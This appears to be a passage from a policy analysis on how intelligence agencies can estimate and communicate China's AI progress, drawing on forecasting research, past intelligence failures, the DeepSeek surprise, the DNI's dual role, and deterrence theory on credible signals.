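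Averaging helped in the British trial as well. Like most people, the analysts tended to give probabilities that totalled more than 100 percent when they judged several hypotheses separately. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's figures to total 100 percent and then averaged them across analysts. Together these steps reduced the mean error by 61 percent. Neither step required the analysts to learn a new technique, and an agency could do the same with the four or five specialists who already work on a rival's AI, though a smaller group would probably gain less.

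It is less clear that combined forecasts beat ordinary intelligence reports. In 2018 Stastny and Lehner claimed that a prediction market inside the American agencies, where officials bet on events and the price serves as a probability, was more accurate than the agencies' reports. The reports contained few numbers, so readers had to estimate the probabilities the text implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* disputes the claim. The readers' estimates closely followed their own opinions, so the comparison may not have measured the reports' accuracy at all. The readers' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's, and slightly more accurate after they read the reports.

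To use these methods on AI, an agency would have to ask questions whose answers it will eventually learn. "Will a Chinese company release a model that matches GPT-5.5 on PortBench by June?" is a suitable question, and people who forecast such things well may deserve more trust on questions that nobody can check. But averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share, such as one they got from the same false report.

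### Judgement or formula

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas have often done better. Mandel and Barnes cite Tetlock's earlier study of political forecasting, in which even the best experts did much worse than the more sophisticated statistical models. Those experts' forecasts explained only about 20 percent of the variation in outcomes, far less than the Canadian analysts' forecasts did. But the two groups answered different questions, and Mandel and Barnes did not test a statistical model on the Canadian analysts' questions.

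Weighting the indicators with a statistical model requires many past cases with known outcomes, and there are hardly any for a rival's hidden AI progress. A formula could still give equal weight to compute, talent, released models and inside knowledge, but those weights would be as much a matter of opinion as any expert's conclusion. The explicit calculation in the invented example has the same weakness, since the analysts had to supply every likelihood ratio themselves.

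Experts can also use evidence that nobody expected. A formula written in 2022 to combine chip imports, publications and test scores would probably have left out distillation and chips rented in Malaysia. An analyst who learned of either could revise the estimate the same day, but the formula would keep producing misleading estimates until somebody changed it.

A fixed formula is also easier for a rival to manipulate. If Washington announced it would measure China's lag by the gap between released models, the Chinese government could tell its companies to delay releases if it feared sabotage, or to tune models to the chosen tests if it wanted to look strong. With a holistic judgement, the rival doesn't know which observation will persuade the experts. It can still try to mislead them with false reports, but it has to make several kinds of evidence agree.

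However, a holistic judgement is hard to reproduce or audit. Two panels could read the same file and estimate different lags, one of four months and the other of nine, and neither might be able to identify where their reasoning diverged. If next year's panel has new members and reaches a different answer, a reader can't easily tell whether the difference reflects a change in the rival or only the change of panel. A formula at least gives the same answer to anyone who enters the same figures.

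An agency can get much of the benefit of both calculation and expert judgement by doing the calculation first and then letting experts adjust the result, as long as they write down by how much and why. Suppose the calculation gives 6 percent and the experts raise it to 10 because a new kind of cooling equipment has appeared at a laboratory's site. A reviewer can then challenge that reason, and over several years the agency can check whether such adjustments have improved its forecasts.

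The DIA already does something similar for qualities that can't be counted. Under its October 2026 guidance on judging an army's will to fight, described in ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*, analysts rate each factor on a five-point scale from significantly strengthening to significantly weakening. They must also support their conclusions with arguments from observable evidence, as Directive 203 requires. Analysts could rate a laboratory's leadership or its access to unpublished methods in the same way.

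### Overall verdicts in public

Several organisations outside government have tried to reach one answer about China and the United States. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness, gives AI a one-word verdict in SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It calls both the present position and the direction of the competition "contested", each with moderate confidence. (SCSP labels this a "confidence interval", which in statistics means a range of values.)

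In America's favour, SCSP cites that its companies have built most of the world's foundation models, that its private investment in 2023 was almost nine times China's, and that the country attracts researchers. In China's favour, it cites the largest number of language-model developers, leading university laboratories, and reports that DeepSeek's V3 outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o. American shares of patents and publications are falling. SCSP treats China's access to hardware as an open question and doesn't estimate how many chips China has.

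SCSP gives no weights for any of this, so a reader can't work out how much American investment would have to fall, or Chinese models improve, before "contested" became "China leads". It lists developments to watch, such as training spread across many organisations, but doesn't say which way each would move the verdict. SCSP is also as confident about the direction as about the present position, which is odd because the future is normally harder to judge.

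*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, examines six "pillars": funding, regulation, talent, the spread of AI through the economy, model performance and compute. It finds that China either trails or has no clear lead in each, and concludes that China is unlikely to sustainably overtake the United States by 2030. Using ratings like Arena's, it estimates that Chinese models are three to six months behind American ones. It describes its estimate of Chinese central government spending as low-confidence.

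This is close to a rule that a country that leads in no pillar will probably not lead overall. The rule works better for the present than for 2030, because a country can be behind in everything and still be catching up. Recorded Future thinks the lag between models is shortening, and it says in a footnote that its forecast assumes the United States can sustain its current pace and advantages.

Recorded Future judges that the spread of AI will very likely decide who benefits most from it, but that it is unclear which country is ahead in spreading it. The most important pillar is therefore the one where the result is least certain. The pillars also overlap, since compute and talent both affect model performance. An assessor who counted a chip shortage under compute and again under weak models would repeat the double counting in the invented example.

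Even so, a reader can recombine Recorded Future's findings for a different purpose, which isn't possible with SCSP's one-word judgement. Someone deciding how far to slow American development would look mainly at the three-to-six-month gap, while someone concerned with economic influence would conclude that it is unclear who leads.

Former officials sometimes sum up a rival's progress in one number. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). That fits CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 and Epoch AI's for GLM-5.3. But if Sullivan based his view partly on published tests like these, his figure adds little evidence to them. The tests also leave out any models that Chinese laboratories have not released.

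Any verdict needs a date. AP's *As the world debates the risks of AI* reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's measure of model intelligence shortly after its release in July 2026. By September it had fallen to ninth, although the model had not changed.

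## Checking the judgement for bias and political pressure

Averaging several analysts' forecasts removes some of their individual errors but leaves any bias they all share. Old estimates of foreign weapons can help reveal such a bias, because the truth about many of those weapons eventually came out. Rereading a current estimate of China's AI won't reveal it, because the true answer is still hidden.

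### Estimates that turned out to be wrong

| Estimate | What the estimators expected | What was true | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1942 | An atomic bomb project perhaps a year ahead of the American one | A small programme that never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction | Assuming that Germany would try as hard as they would |
| Soviet Union, July 1949 | First bomb most likely in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest | First test on 29 August 1949 | Underestimating the uranium supply and the help from spies |
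| Soviet Union, 1958 | Up to 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s | About four ready for launch in 1961 | Confusing what factories could make with what the government would order |
| Soviet Union, 1976 (Team B) | About 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | About 235 | Starting from the worst view of Soviet intentions |
| Iraq, 2002 | Chemical and biological weapons and a revived nuclear programme | No stockpiles, and no nuclear weapons programme since 1991 | Taking missing evidence as a sign of concealment |

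In 1942 James Conant, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead. German chemists had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg was one of the world's best physicists. But German officials decided against an all-out effort that year because they doubted that a bomb would be ready in time to affect the war. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, had looked through the lecture lists in a German journal and found most physicists teaching their usual courses, which did not suggest a crash programme. By early 1944 British intelligence believed that no large German project existed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, later wrote that he had to assume there was one until he had proof otherwise. An American mission found that proof in German papers in Strasbourg in November 1944. Groves's assumption was a sensible basis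 for deciding how hard to work during a war, but it was wrong by more than two years as an estimate of German progress.

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. They gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, eight years after the first American test, but the Soviets took only four years. The analysts thought a shortage of uranium ore would hold the Soviets back, and didn't know how much Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had told Moscow about the bomb's design. The CIA was still giving the mid-1953 date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test.

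The fear of a missile gap grew after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts could see few launch sites, so they based their estimates largely on what Soviet industry could produce. Nikita Khrushchev's government had chosen to build only a few of its first, cumbersome missiles and wait for a better design. In June 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. Satellite photographs led them to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 in September. For much of the 1960s, they then underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build.

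Those underestimates were one reason George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outsiders review the agencies' evidence in 1976. The panel on Soviet aims, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. It accused the agencies of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The criticism had some merit, since Soviet military writers did discuss how to fight and win such a war. But when Team B found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway.

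Iraq was a similar case. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies underestimated its nuclear programme. Inspectors then discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium with a method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and few analysts had expected anyone to use. Having missed that programme, analysts found it easier to believe in 2002 that Iraq was hiding another. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that analysts had in effect required proof that Iraq had disarmed. It found no case of officials pressing analysts to change a judgement, but thought that the atmosphere had discouraged doubt.

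These estimates are famous because they were wrong, so they can't show how often agencies make such mistakes. Most of the Canadian forecasts that Mandel and Barnes scored were right. The famous estimates are better evidence of how agencies go wrong, and of a tendency to overcorrect after an embarrassing mistake.

### The same errors in estimates of AI

An analyst who counts China's chips and assumes that they will all go into frontier training would repeat the missile-gap error. Assuming that a shortage of chips will hold China back for years could repeat the error of 1949, when the supply of uranium ore seemed to limit how soon the Soviets could build a bomb. Estimates of smuggled chips vary so widely that nobody knows the size of the shortage very well. Theft could also save a rival more time in AI than it did with the bomb. The Soviets still had to build reactors and make plutonium after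 stealing the design, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished model.

The errors of Team B and the Iraq analysts are easy to repeat with any secretive rival. Someone convinced that China has a hidden model can take researchers' silence as secrecy and their continued publication as a cover story. If silence is evidence for a hidden model, continued publication must be evidence against it, so analysts who wouldn't lower their estimate after publication shouldn't raise it after silence. In the invented example, analysts gave silence a 60 percent chance if the rival had such a model and a 30 percent chance if it didn't. Continued publication therefore has a 40 percent chance if the model exists and a 70 percent chance if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 0.57. From a prior of 10 percent, silence alone would raise the probability of a hidden model to 18 percent, and continued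 publication would lower it to 6 percent.

### The DeepSeek surprise

In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials of the Biden and Trump administrations, as well as many leading AI developers. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* collects what was already public. Chinese media had published admiring profiles of the company since 2023, which described its aim of building artificial general intelligence and the size of its new office, 1,950 square metres. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about its abilities several times. DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, offered developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) in vouchers for computing power.

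Some of these clues look stronger in hindsight than they would have at the time. An office of that size holds perhaps 200 people, and many start-ups are that big. The vouchers pointed to Hangzhou's AI industry as a whole. DeepSeek's releases were much stronger evidence. Anyone could try a preview of R1 from November, and DeepSeek had published the V3 report in December.

Whether intelligence failed depends on whether the agencies overlooked DeepSeek, knew about it without warning anyone senior, or gave a warning that officials ignored. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, so at least a few people in national security had noticed the company. The article infers from officials' surprise that the agencies had done some initial research but given no proper warning. Senator Warner's remark that R1 caught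 the agencies off guard supports this. But an official who ignored a warning has a good reason to say there was none, and the agencies can't easily contradict him because their reports are classified. Congress could settle the matter by asking for every report from before 20 January 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, with its date and a list of who read it.

A failure to warn is the most likely explanation on the public evidence. The Cipher Brief blames the failure partly on the agencies still devoting most of their effort to traditional security threats, and partly on rules that treat a conversation with an American company as intelligence collection. It proposes yearly public assessments of important technologies, and a centre for economic and technological intelligence with its own authority to analyse all sources.

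Officials had less reason to be surprised by the timing. OpenAI had told them to expect a lead of four to six months, and R1 arrived a little over four months after the company's first reasoning model. R1 should have changed their view of the lag less than their view of which Chinese companies could build such a model and how much computing they needed. Many people took it as a sign that China was about to draw level. Mint's opinion column *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* compares R1 with Sputnik and argues that a party-state can pour resources into a few spectacular successes without keeping up across a whole economy. The comparison fits because Sputnik also proved that the Soviets had a powerful rocket, and Americans wrongly inferred that they would soon have hundreds. It is less reassuring about the long run, since the Soviet Union did overtake the United States in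 the number of intercontinental missiles about a decade later.

### Why China always seems to be catching up

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued in ChinaTalk in December 2026 that many Americans have never got over the DeepSeek shock. Evaluations keep finding Chinese models months behind, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or winning. She asked people there how large a lead would allow a slowdown, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks they implicitly assume that a larger lead is always better, in which case "get ahead first" will always be a reason to postpone regulation.

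Qian examines six beliefs behind this impression. Three concern AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data) and three concern its use (commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models, and adoption). She finds the same mistakes in many of them. People treat the ambitions in Chinese policy documents as achievements, resources as useful capability, or one example as typical of the whole country.

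Talent is an example of the last mistake. Yang Zhilin and Yao Shunyu returned to China, but most of the established researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed in America. Qian adds that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, and that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. But if DeepSeek can stay within months of the frontier with so few people, its researchers are probably very productive, or copying saves them a lot of work.

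China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and extra electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. Qian also points out that China has less electricity per person, which seems irrelevant, since a data centre needs spare power nearby, not a high national average. On data, she argues that China's surveillance records do little to help build frontier models. Developers in both countries pre-train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet, and Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content. Recent gains come increasingly from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model particular skills with specialised data. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent in late 2026. China's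 industry for producing such data is still young, and its laboratories buy some of the data they need.

Qian herself mentions a serious counterargument, that benchmarks may not capture everything. China could have a secret project, or advantages outside the models that will matter more later.

Chip counts can't rule out a secret project. The training run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example used 100,000 chips, less than 6 percent of the roughly 1.8 million H100 equivalents that Zakaria estimates are inside China, and an error of that size would be easy to miss. But the count would be just as uncertain if China had no secret project, so the uncertainty is not evidence that one exists. Anyone who believes there is one should state a probability and say what observation would lower it, which Team B did not do for the undetected submarine system it suspected.

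The argument about advantages outside the models is stronger. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, puts the American lead in models at six to nine months in The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and thinks America has about seven times as much compute as China. But China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States, and Wang thinks China also has more researchers and better-organised efforts to spread AI through the economy. He used to think these advantages favoured China in the long run, if it could overcome its shortage of chips. His view hardly conflicts with Qian's, because Qian asks only whether such advantages could change the frontier during a slowdown. Chips are a tighter limit than electricity over several months, though that might reverse over ten years.

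Some of China's strengths elsewhere are also a response to its weakness in chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' pursuit of other goals partly to constraints on the industry. The impression that China is catching up also has some basis in cyber abilities, where AISI measured a narrowing gap. Qian is right that a steady lag of six to eight months isn't catching up, but an official worried about hacking could reasonably disagree with her based on AISI's results.

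### Who gains from which answer

Most people who give an opinion on China's progress want a particular policy, and some answers help them more than others:

| Who | Answer that helps them | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory opposed to regulation | China is close behind | Rules would let China overtake |
| A laboratory that wants protection from copying | China is close, but only because it copies | The government should restrict access to American models |
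| An advocate of export controls | China is behind because it lacks chips | The controls work and should be tighter |
| A chip seller | China's own chips are nearly good enough | A ban loses sales without slowing China |
| An intelligence agency | China may be further ahead than it looks | A miss brings more blame than a false alarm |
| A safety advocate who wants a slowdown | China is far behind | A slowdown would cost little |

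Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies have used such answers. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technology such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sold services to the armed forces, took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". The Defense Department's request for AI spending grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though this alone doesn't show that lobbying caused the increase. According to the article, some people who talk of a race do sincerely believe in it.

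Safety advocates deserve the same scrutiny. It would be easier for an American government to slow down if Qian were right, and her essay is partly an argument against using China as an excuse not to regulate. This gives readers reason to ask whether she looked as hard for evidence that China is ahead as for evidence that it is behind, but not to reject her figures, which anyone can check. Claims that go against the speaker's interest, such as CAISI's report of a shorter Chinese lag in July 2026, deserve extra weight.

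A subtler problem arises when an agency's analysts and the president both allow for a miss being worse than a false alarm, which counts the difference twice. In the earlier formula, a president for whom a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act above 10 percent. Suppose analysts privately put the chance of a hidden model at 6 percent but report 12, because they too would suffer more from a miss. The president then acts, although he would have waited if they had reported 6. Analysts should therefore report what they believe and let the president weigh the harm of each error. The Iraq estimate brought heavy blame for a false alarm, but only because an invasion let inspectors search the country. A false alarm about a secret Chinese model might never come to light.

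Beijing's judgement of American progress is also subject to bias. Chinese laboratories that want state money gain if the American lead looks large, while officials who promote self-reliance gain if it looks small. Chinese officials may also mistake American companies' advertisements about an AI war for statements of government intentions.

### The intelligence director's second job

In October 2026 President Trump made one person responsible for both the judgement and much of the policy that depends on it. Jay Clayton had been Director of National Intelligence since August. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes a career in corporate law, financial regulation and criminal prosecution, with no background in AI research. On 4 October Trump also named him head of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay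 Clayton* (2026), its mission is to ensure that America continues to lead, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) says the job puts Clayton in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

There are good arguments for the combination. Analysts can't produce a useful estimate without knowing which decision it is for, and someone who attends the policy meetings knows that. Clayton can also ask American companies what they hold in private and compare it with secret reporting on China, which few other officials could do. The DeepSeek surprise suggests that facts can go unused when nobody is responsible for bringing them to the president. In 1962 John McCone, a CIA director who took part in policy discussions, correctly suspected that the Soviets were putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, although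 the agencies had formally estimated that this was unlikely.

The argument against Clayton holding both jobs is that he would have to report his own failure if the policy were failing. As head of the task force, he is supposed to keep America ahead, and as intelligence director he has to tell the president whether it is. Sherman Kent, who shaped the American system of intelligence estimates, wanted analysts close enough to policymakers to get guidance but not so close that they lost their objectivity. William Casey, who ran the CIA under President Reagan, also sat in the cabinet and pushed policies of his own. Secretary of State George Shultz came to distrust the agency's intelligence for that reason, and such distrust makes even an accurate report less useful.

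KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in September Clayton rejected calls for a pause because other countries were continuing to develop AI, adding that no American should think it "a good strategy". After his appointment he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Whether a pause is wise depends partly on how far behind China is, which his analysts have to judge. They might hesitate to report a comfortable American lead when their director has publicly opposed a pause.

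However, in his written answers in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026), he promised intelligence "independent of political considerations" and analysis that meets Directive 203. He also wrote that his public statements would always reflect the agencies' current assessments. But when senators asked whether he would correct a senior official who made false claims about foreign interference in elections, he promised only to give the assessments to the president, policymakers, commanders and the committee. If he handled false claims about AI the same way, Congress would hear the agencies' view, but the public might hear only the official's.

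The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started the 120 days, so its report is due around 12 February 2027, though Hindustan Times reports that the work could be extended. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. None of these topics is China's AI progress, so the task force may be relying on the agencies to assess it, or taking the answer for granted.

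Clayton's policy work has grown since then. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force to serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's task force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Isenstadt and Curi reported on 23 November, in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (2026), that Clayton would also act as national cyber director until the Senate confirms a permanent one. On 3 December members of the task force met six companies that had signed Trump's voluntary accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they set, including 31 December for each company to hire an external auditor and 31 January for minimum standards of internal control.

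*The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that people in Washington have mostly praised Clayton's leadership of the task force. That praise is for his handling of companies, so it is little evidence that estimates of China have stayed objective, though nothing published so far shows that the estimates have changed. If the next annual threat assessment, the first under Clayton, describes China as closer than the 2026 edition did, readers should look for the evidence behind the change. Directive 203 requires analysts to explain such a change, but readers will have fewer ways to check it because CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November.

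A simple safeguard would be to have the chairman of the National Intelligence Council, instead of Clayton, approve the estimate of China's progress and send it to the president and Congress at the same time. Clayton would still have influence, because the council works for him, but he could no longer revise the estimate unnoticed.

### Which remedies have worked

Team B is the best-known *red team*, a group whose job is to challenge an existing judgement. Its record is poor, and a Senate committee later criticised it for representing only one side of the debate. Red teams can also be too cautious. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, a red team was less sure than the CIA's lead analysts that he was there. He was there, which shows that a challenge doesn't always improve a judgement, although one case doesn't prove that the lead analysts had the better estimate. Experiments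 by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that people who truly disagree stimulate more original thinking in a group than people told to play devil's advocate. An agency reviewing its view of China could therefore appoint one person who thinks the lag is three months and another who thinks it is a year.

Recorded dissents have sometimes been right and sometimes wrong. In 2002 the Energy Department was right about the aluminium tubes, yet it agreed with the majority that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. In June 1961 the Navy put the number of Soviet missile launchers much lower than the majority did, and the Air Force put it higher. The Navy was nearly right, but it also competed with the Air Force for money, so a reader who discounted estimates from interested parties would have ignored the best one available. Dissents are most useful when they include their evidence, because readers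 can then consider more than the dissenter's motives.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a stronger version for a future government AI project. A technical worker's dissent would have to be resolved, and a surrogate could argue the case to keep the worker anonymous. She would also separate the people who estimate the project's risks from those who manage them. But she has one division both track rivals' progress and prepare responses to it, which recreates Clayton's problem on a smaller scale. An intelligence project would do better to separate those two tasks as well.

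The value of an outside review depends on what the reviewers know. In 1957 the Gaither committee, a group of prominent outsiders appointed by President Eisenhower, warned of a Soviet missile threat that proved greatly exaggerated. The committee knew no more about the launch sites than the agencies did. Satellite photographs did far more to correct that estimate, as the Strasbourg papers did for the estimate of Germany's progress towards a bomb. An agency unsure about China's AI may gain more by looking for one decisive observation than by commissioning another review. However, evidence helps only if people are willing to change their minds. Inspectors searched Iraq for months before the 2003 invasion without finding the weapons, but the estimate that Iraq had them did not change.

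The evidence for scored forecasts is better, though it comes mostly from ordinary political questions. They can also reveal bias if the agency records the direction of each error. Suppose analysts predict how many months behind the best American model each new Chinese release will be, and a testing institute then measures it:

average error = average of (predicted lag − measured lag).

If the predictions are 4, 5, 3 and 4 months and the measurements are 8, 6, 6 and 7, the average error is −2.75 months, so the analysts make China look closer than it is. Four cases are weak evidence, because if errors were equally likely in either direction, all four would fall on the same side one time in eight. With eight cases it would be one time in 128, and Chinese companies release important models often enough for an agency to collect eight within a year or two. The test wouldn't cover secret models,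 but an agency that consistently misjudges the models it will soon be able to test has probably misjudged the secret ones too.

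## Telling the rival and being believed

Even an unbiased judgement mainly convinces people who know how the analysts reached it, and the rival's leaders don't. Yet a government may need those leaders to believe its judgement. MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for superintelligence by threatening sabotage, works only if Beijing expects Washington to notice such a bid and act. A negotiated slowdown would require each side to accept at least part of the other's account of who is ahead.

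### Three messages

A government that has judged its rival's progress might tell the rival, "We know how far along you are," "We judge you far enough behind that we will slow down," or "We will act when our agencies judge that you have crossed the line." The rival would have to believe something different in each case.

The rival will take "we know how far you are" seriously only if it believes the sender has evidence beyond what is public. Anyone who reads CAISI's reports can say "about six months behind". A more specific claim is fairly easy to test, because the rival's leaders can ask their own laboratories whether it is true. The sender might lie to make the rival waste effort hunting for spies, or name a figure it is unsure of and watch the reaction. Khrushchev knew how many missiles he had, but leaders in Beijing may know little about what is on DeepSeek's servers, and developers can't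 always tell what their own models can do. A true claim about AI might therefore look false to the rival's leaders.

A promise to slow down works only if the rival believes that the sender thinks it is ahead and is actually slowing down. The sender might be trying to get the rival to relax while it continues its research in secret, or it might be presenting a failed training run as generosity. The promise also gives the rival a reason to lie. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so a rival that wants the slowdown to continue has a reason to appear further behind than it is.

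The warning about crossing a line requires the most trust. The rival must believe that the sender's agencies would notice a crossing and report it honestly, and that the government would act if the line were crossed and hold back otherwise. Thomas Schelling, an economist who developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence, pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step deters only if standing still is safe. The rival may suspect that the sender is bluffing, or that it has already decided to attack and wants a finding from its agencies as an excuse.

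The rival also hears what the sender's politicians tell their own voters. In July 2026, Representative Michael McCaul said that China "is no longer months behind us in AI development", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. He had just led colleagues through a war game about Chinese cyberattacks and what would follow if China obtained AI as good as Mythos Preview. In British and American tests published that month, the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber abilities. If Washington then told Beijing privately that it felt far enough ahead to slow down, Beijing would have to decide which statement was sincere. Clayton's public rejection of a pause would make the private message even harder to believe.

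### A judgement without a public trigger

In September 1962, President Kennedy warned publicly that Soviet ground-to-ground missiles in Cuba would raise the gravest issues. The warning failed because Khrushchev was already sending them, but both sides knew what it referred to, since a missile was either in Cuba or not.

Suppose Washington instead warned that it would act when its agencies judged that China was about to automate AI research. Beijing couldn't predict when Washington would act, because an overall judgement doesn't depend on any one measurement passing a stated level. Even the analysts may not know beforehand which observation will persuade them.

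Beijing also could not tell whether they had reached the conclusion honestly or because the president had asked for it. The reasoning would be classified, and the official presenting the conclusion might be responsible for keeping America ahead, as Clayton is.

Finally, Beijing couldn't prove the judgement wrong. It could open a suspected data centre to visitors, but the analysts could reply that the real project was somewhere else. Iraq had this problem before the 2003 invasion, when inspectors' failure to find weapons didn't change the American estimate. Saddam Hussein made the problem worse because, as he later told an American interrogator, he feared Iran and was reluctant to reveal how weak he was. A rival that is behind in AI might likewise prefer to hide that from its other enemies.

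The secrecy and flexibility that protect a holistic judgement from manipulation are therefore a disadvantage when a government wants to use it as a threat. Let *a* be the chance that the sender attacks if the rival crosses the line, and *b* the chance that it attacks by mistake if the rival doesn't. Let L be the rival's loss from an attack, and G its expected gain from going ahead, after allowing for the chance that an attack spoils the project. The rival does better to stop if

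(*a* − *b*) × L > G.

Suppose L is 100 and G is 40. If both sides can see the line, *a* might be 80 percent and *b* 5 percent. The left side is then 75, which is more than G, so the rival stops. If the sender relies on an opaque judgement, *a* might be 50 percent and *b* 30 percent. The left side is then 20, which is less than G, so the rival goes ahead despite a 50 percent chance of attack, because stopping would only reduce that chance to 30 percent.

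Lowering the threshold for action may not help. A government that fears a miss more than a false alarm will act on weaker evidence, which raises both *a* and *b*. If its evidence barely distinguishes a dangerous project from an ordinary cloud business, the two will rise by almost the same amount.

Supporters of MAIM reply that a vague line can make a rival more cautious, as NATO's does with Russian aircraft. This is true if the rival becomes safer by keeping its distance, as a Russian pilot does by turning back. But a Chinese company that stops work on automating AI research and keeps building data centres for chatbots may look just as suspicious as before.

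### Why words alone change little

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight when both could avoid the costs of war by agreeing on the likely outcome in advance. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and war would cost each of them $20. If they agree that each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), and both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from war and won't accept less, so no division of $100 can satisfy both.

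States often have different expectations because each has private information about its own strength and willingness to fight. They could in principle share this information, but Fearon argues that each also has *incentives to misrepresent* it. A state may exaggerate its strength and determination to win concessions, or hide its strength to avoid attention until it is ready to attack.

Fearon then lets the threatened state make an announcement before the other decides how much to demand. In the model, if the state loses nothing by making it, the announcement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war. If the demanding state asked for less whenever it heard "we will fight", every threatened state would say it, including those that wouldn't fight, and the demanding state would learn nothing from hearing it. Fearon allows an exception when the same states deal with each other often enough,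 in similar situations, for a reputation for honesty to be worth keeping.

Russia faced a similar problem in July 1914. On 21 July, its foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already discounted such a warning three days earlier, when he wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Russians meant their warning, but they would have had reason to say the same thing if they had been bluffing.

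An invented calculation shows how little such a warning should change a rival's mind. Suppose that 30 percent of governments that might threaten to sabotage an AI project are sincere, and that sincere governments always issue the warning. The rest are bluffers, and they issue the same warning 90 percent of the time. A rival that hears it should believe that the sender is sincere with probability

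0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.32.

Its belief has risen from 30 percent to 32. Now suppose that issuing the warning costs so much that only 10 percent of bluffers are willing to do it. The probability becomes

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 0.81.

With the earlier values of L and G, and ignoring mistaken attacks, the rival should stop if it thinks the sender is more than 40 percent likely to attack. The free warning leaves the rival's estimate below that level, and the expensive one raises it well above. But the expense must deter mainly bluffers. If it also deterred half of the sincere governments, the warning would raise the estimate only to 68 percent.

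Such a message is a *costly signal*. Fearon lists five common ones: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making promises that would hurt a leader politically at home if they proved false. Many of them work by creating a real risk of war, which a determined state fears less than a bluffer does. A government that uses them to make its warnings more believable could therefore also make war more likely.

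A costly signal is harder to find for a slowdown in AI. Delaying a release loses a company about as much revenue if it keeps training in secret as if it has stopped, so the rival learns little from the delay. A better signal would be to let the rival see that the company had switched off its largest training cluster, or lent it to hospitals and universities for six months. A company that had stopped frontier training would lose little by this, but one that wanted to continue in secret would lose the chips it needed.

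### When belief isn't enough

Fearon's second explanation for war is that two states may fail to agree, even if they know everything about each other, because one of them will have reason to break the agreement later. He compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who can't safely turn their backs on each other.

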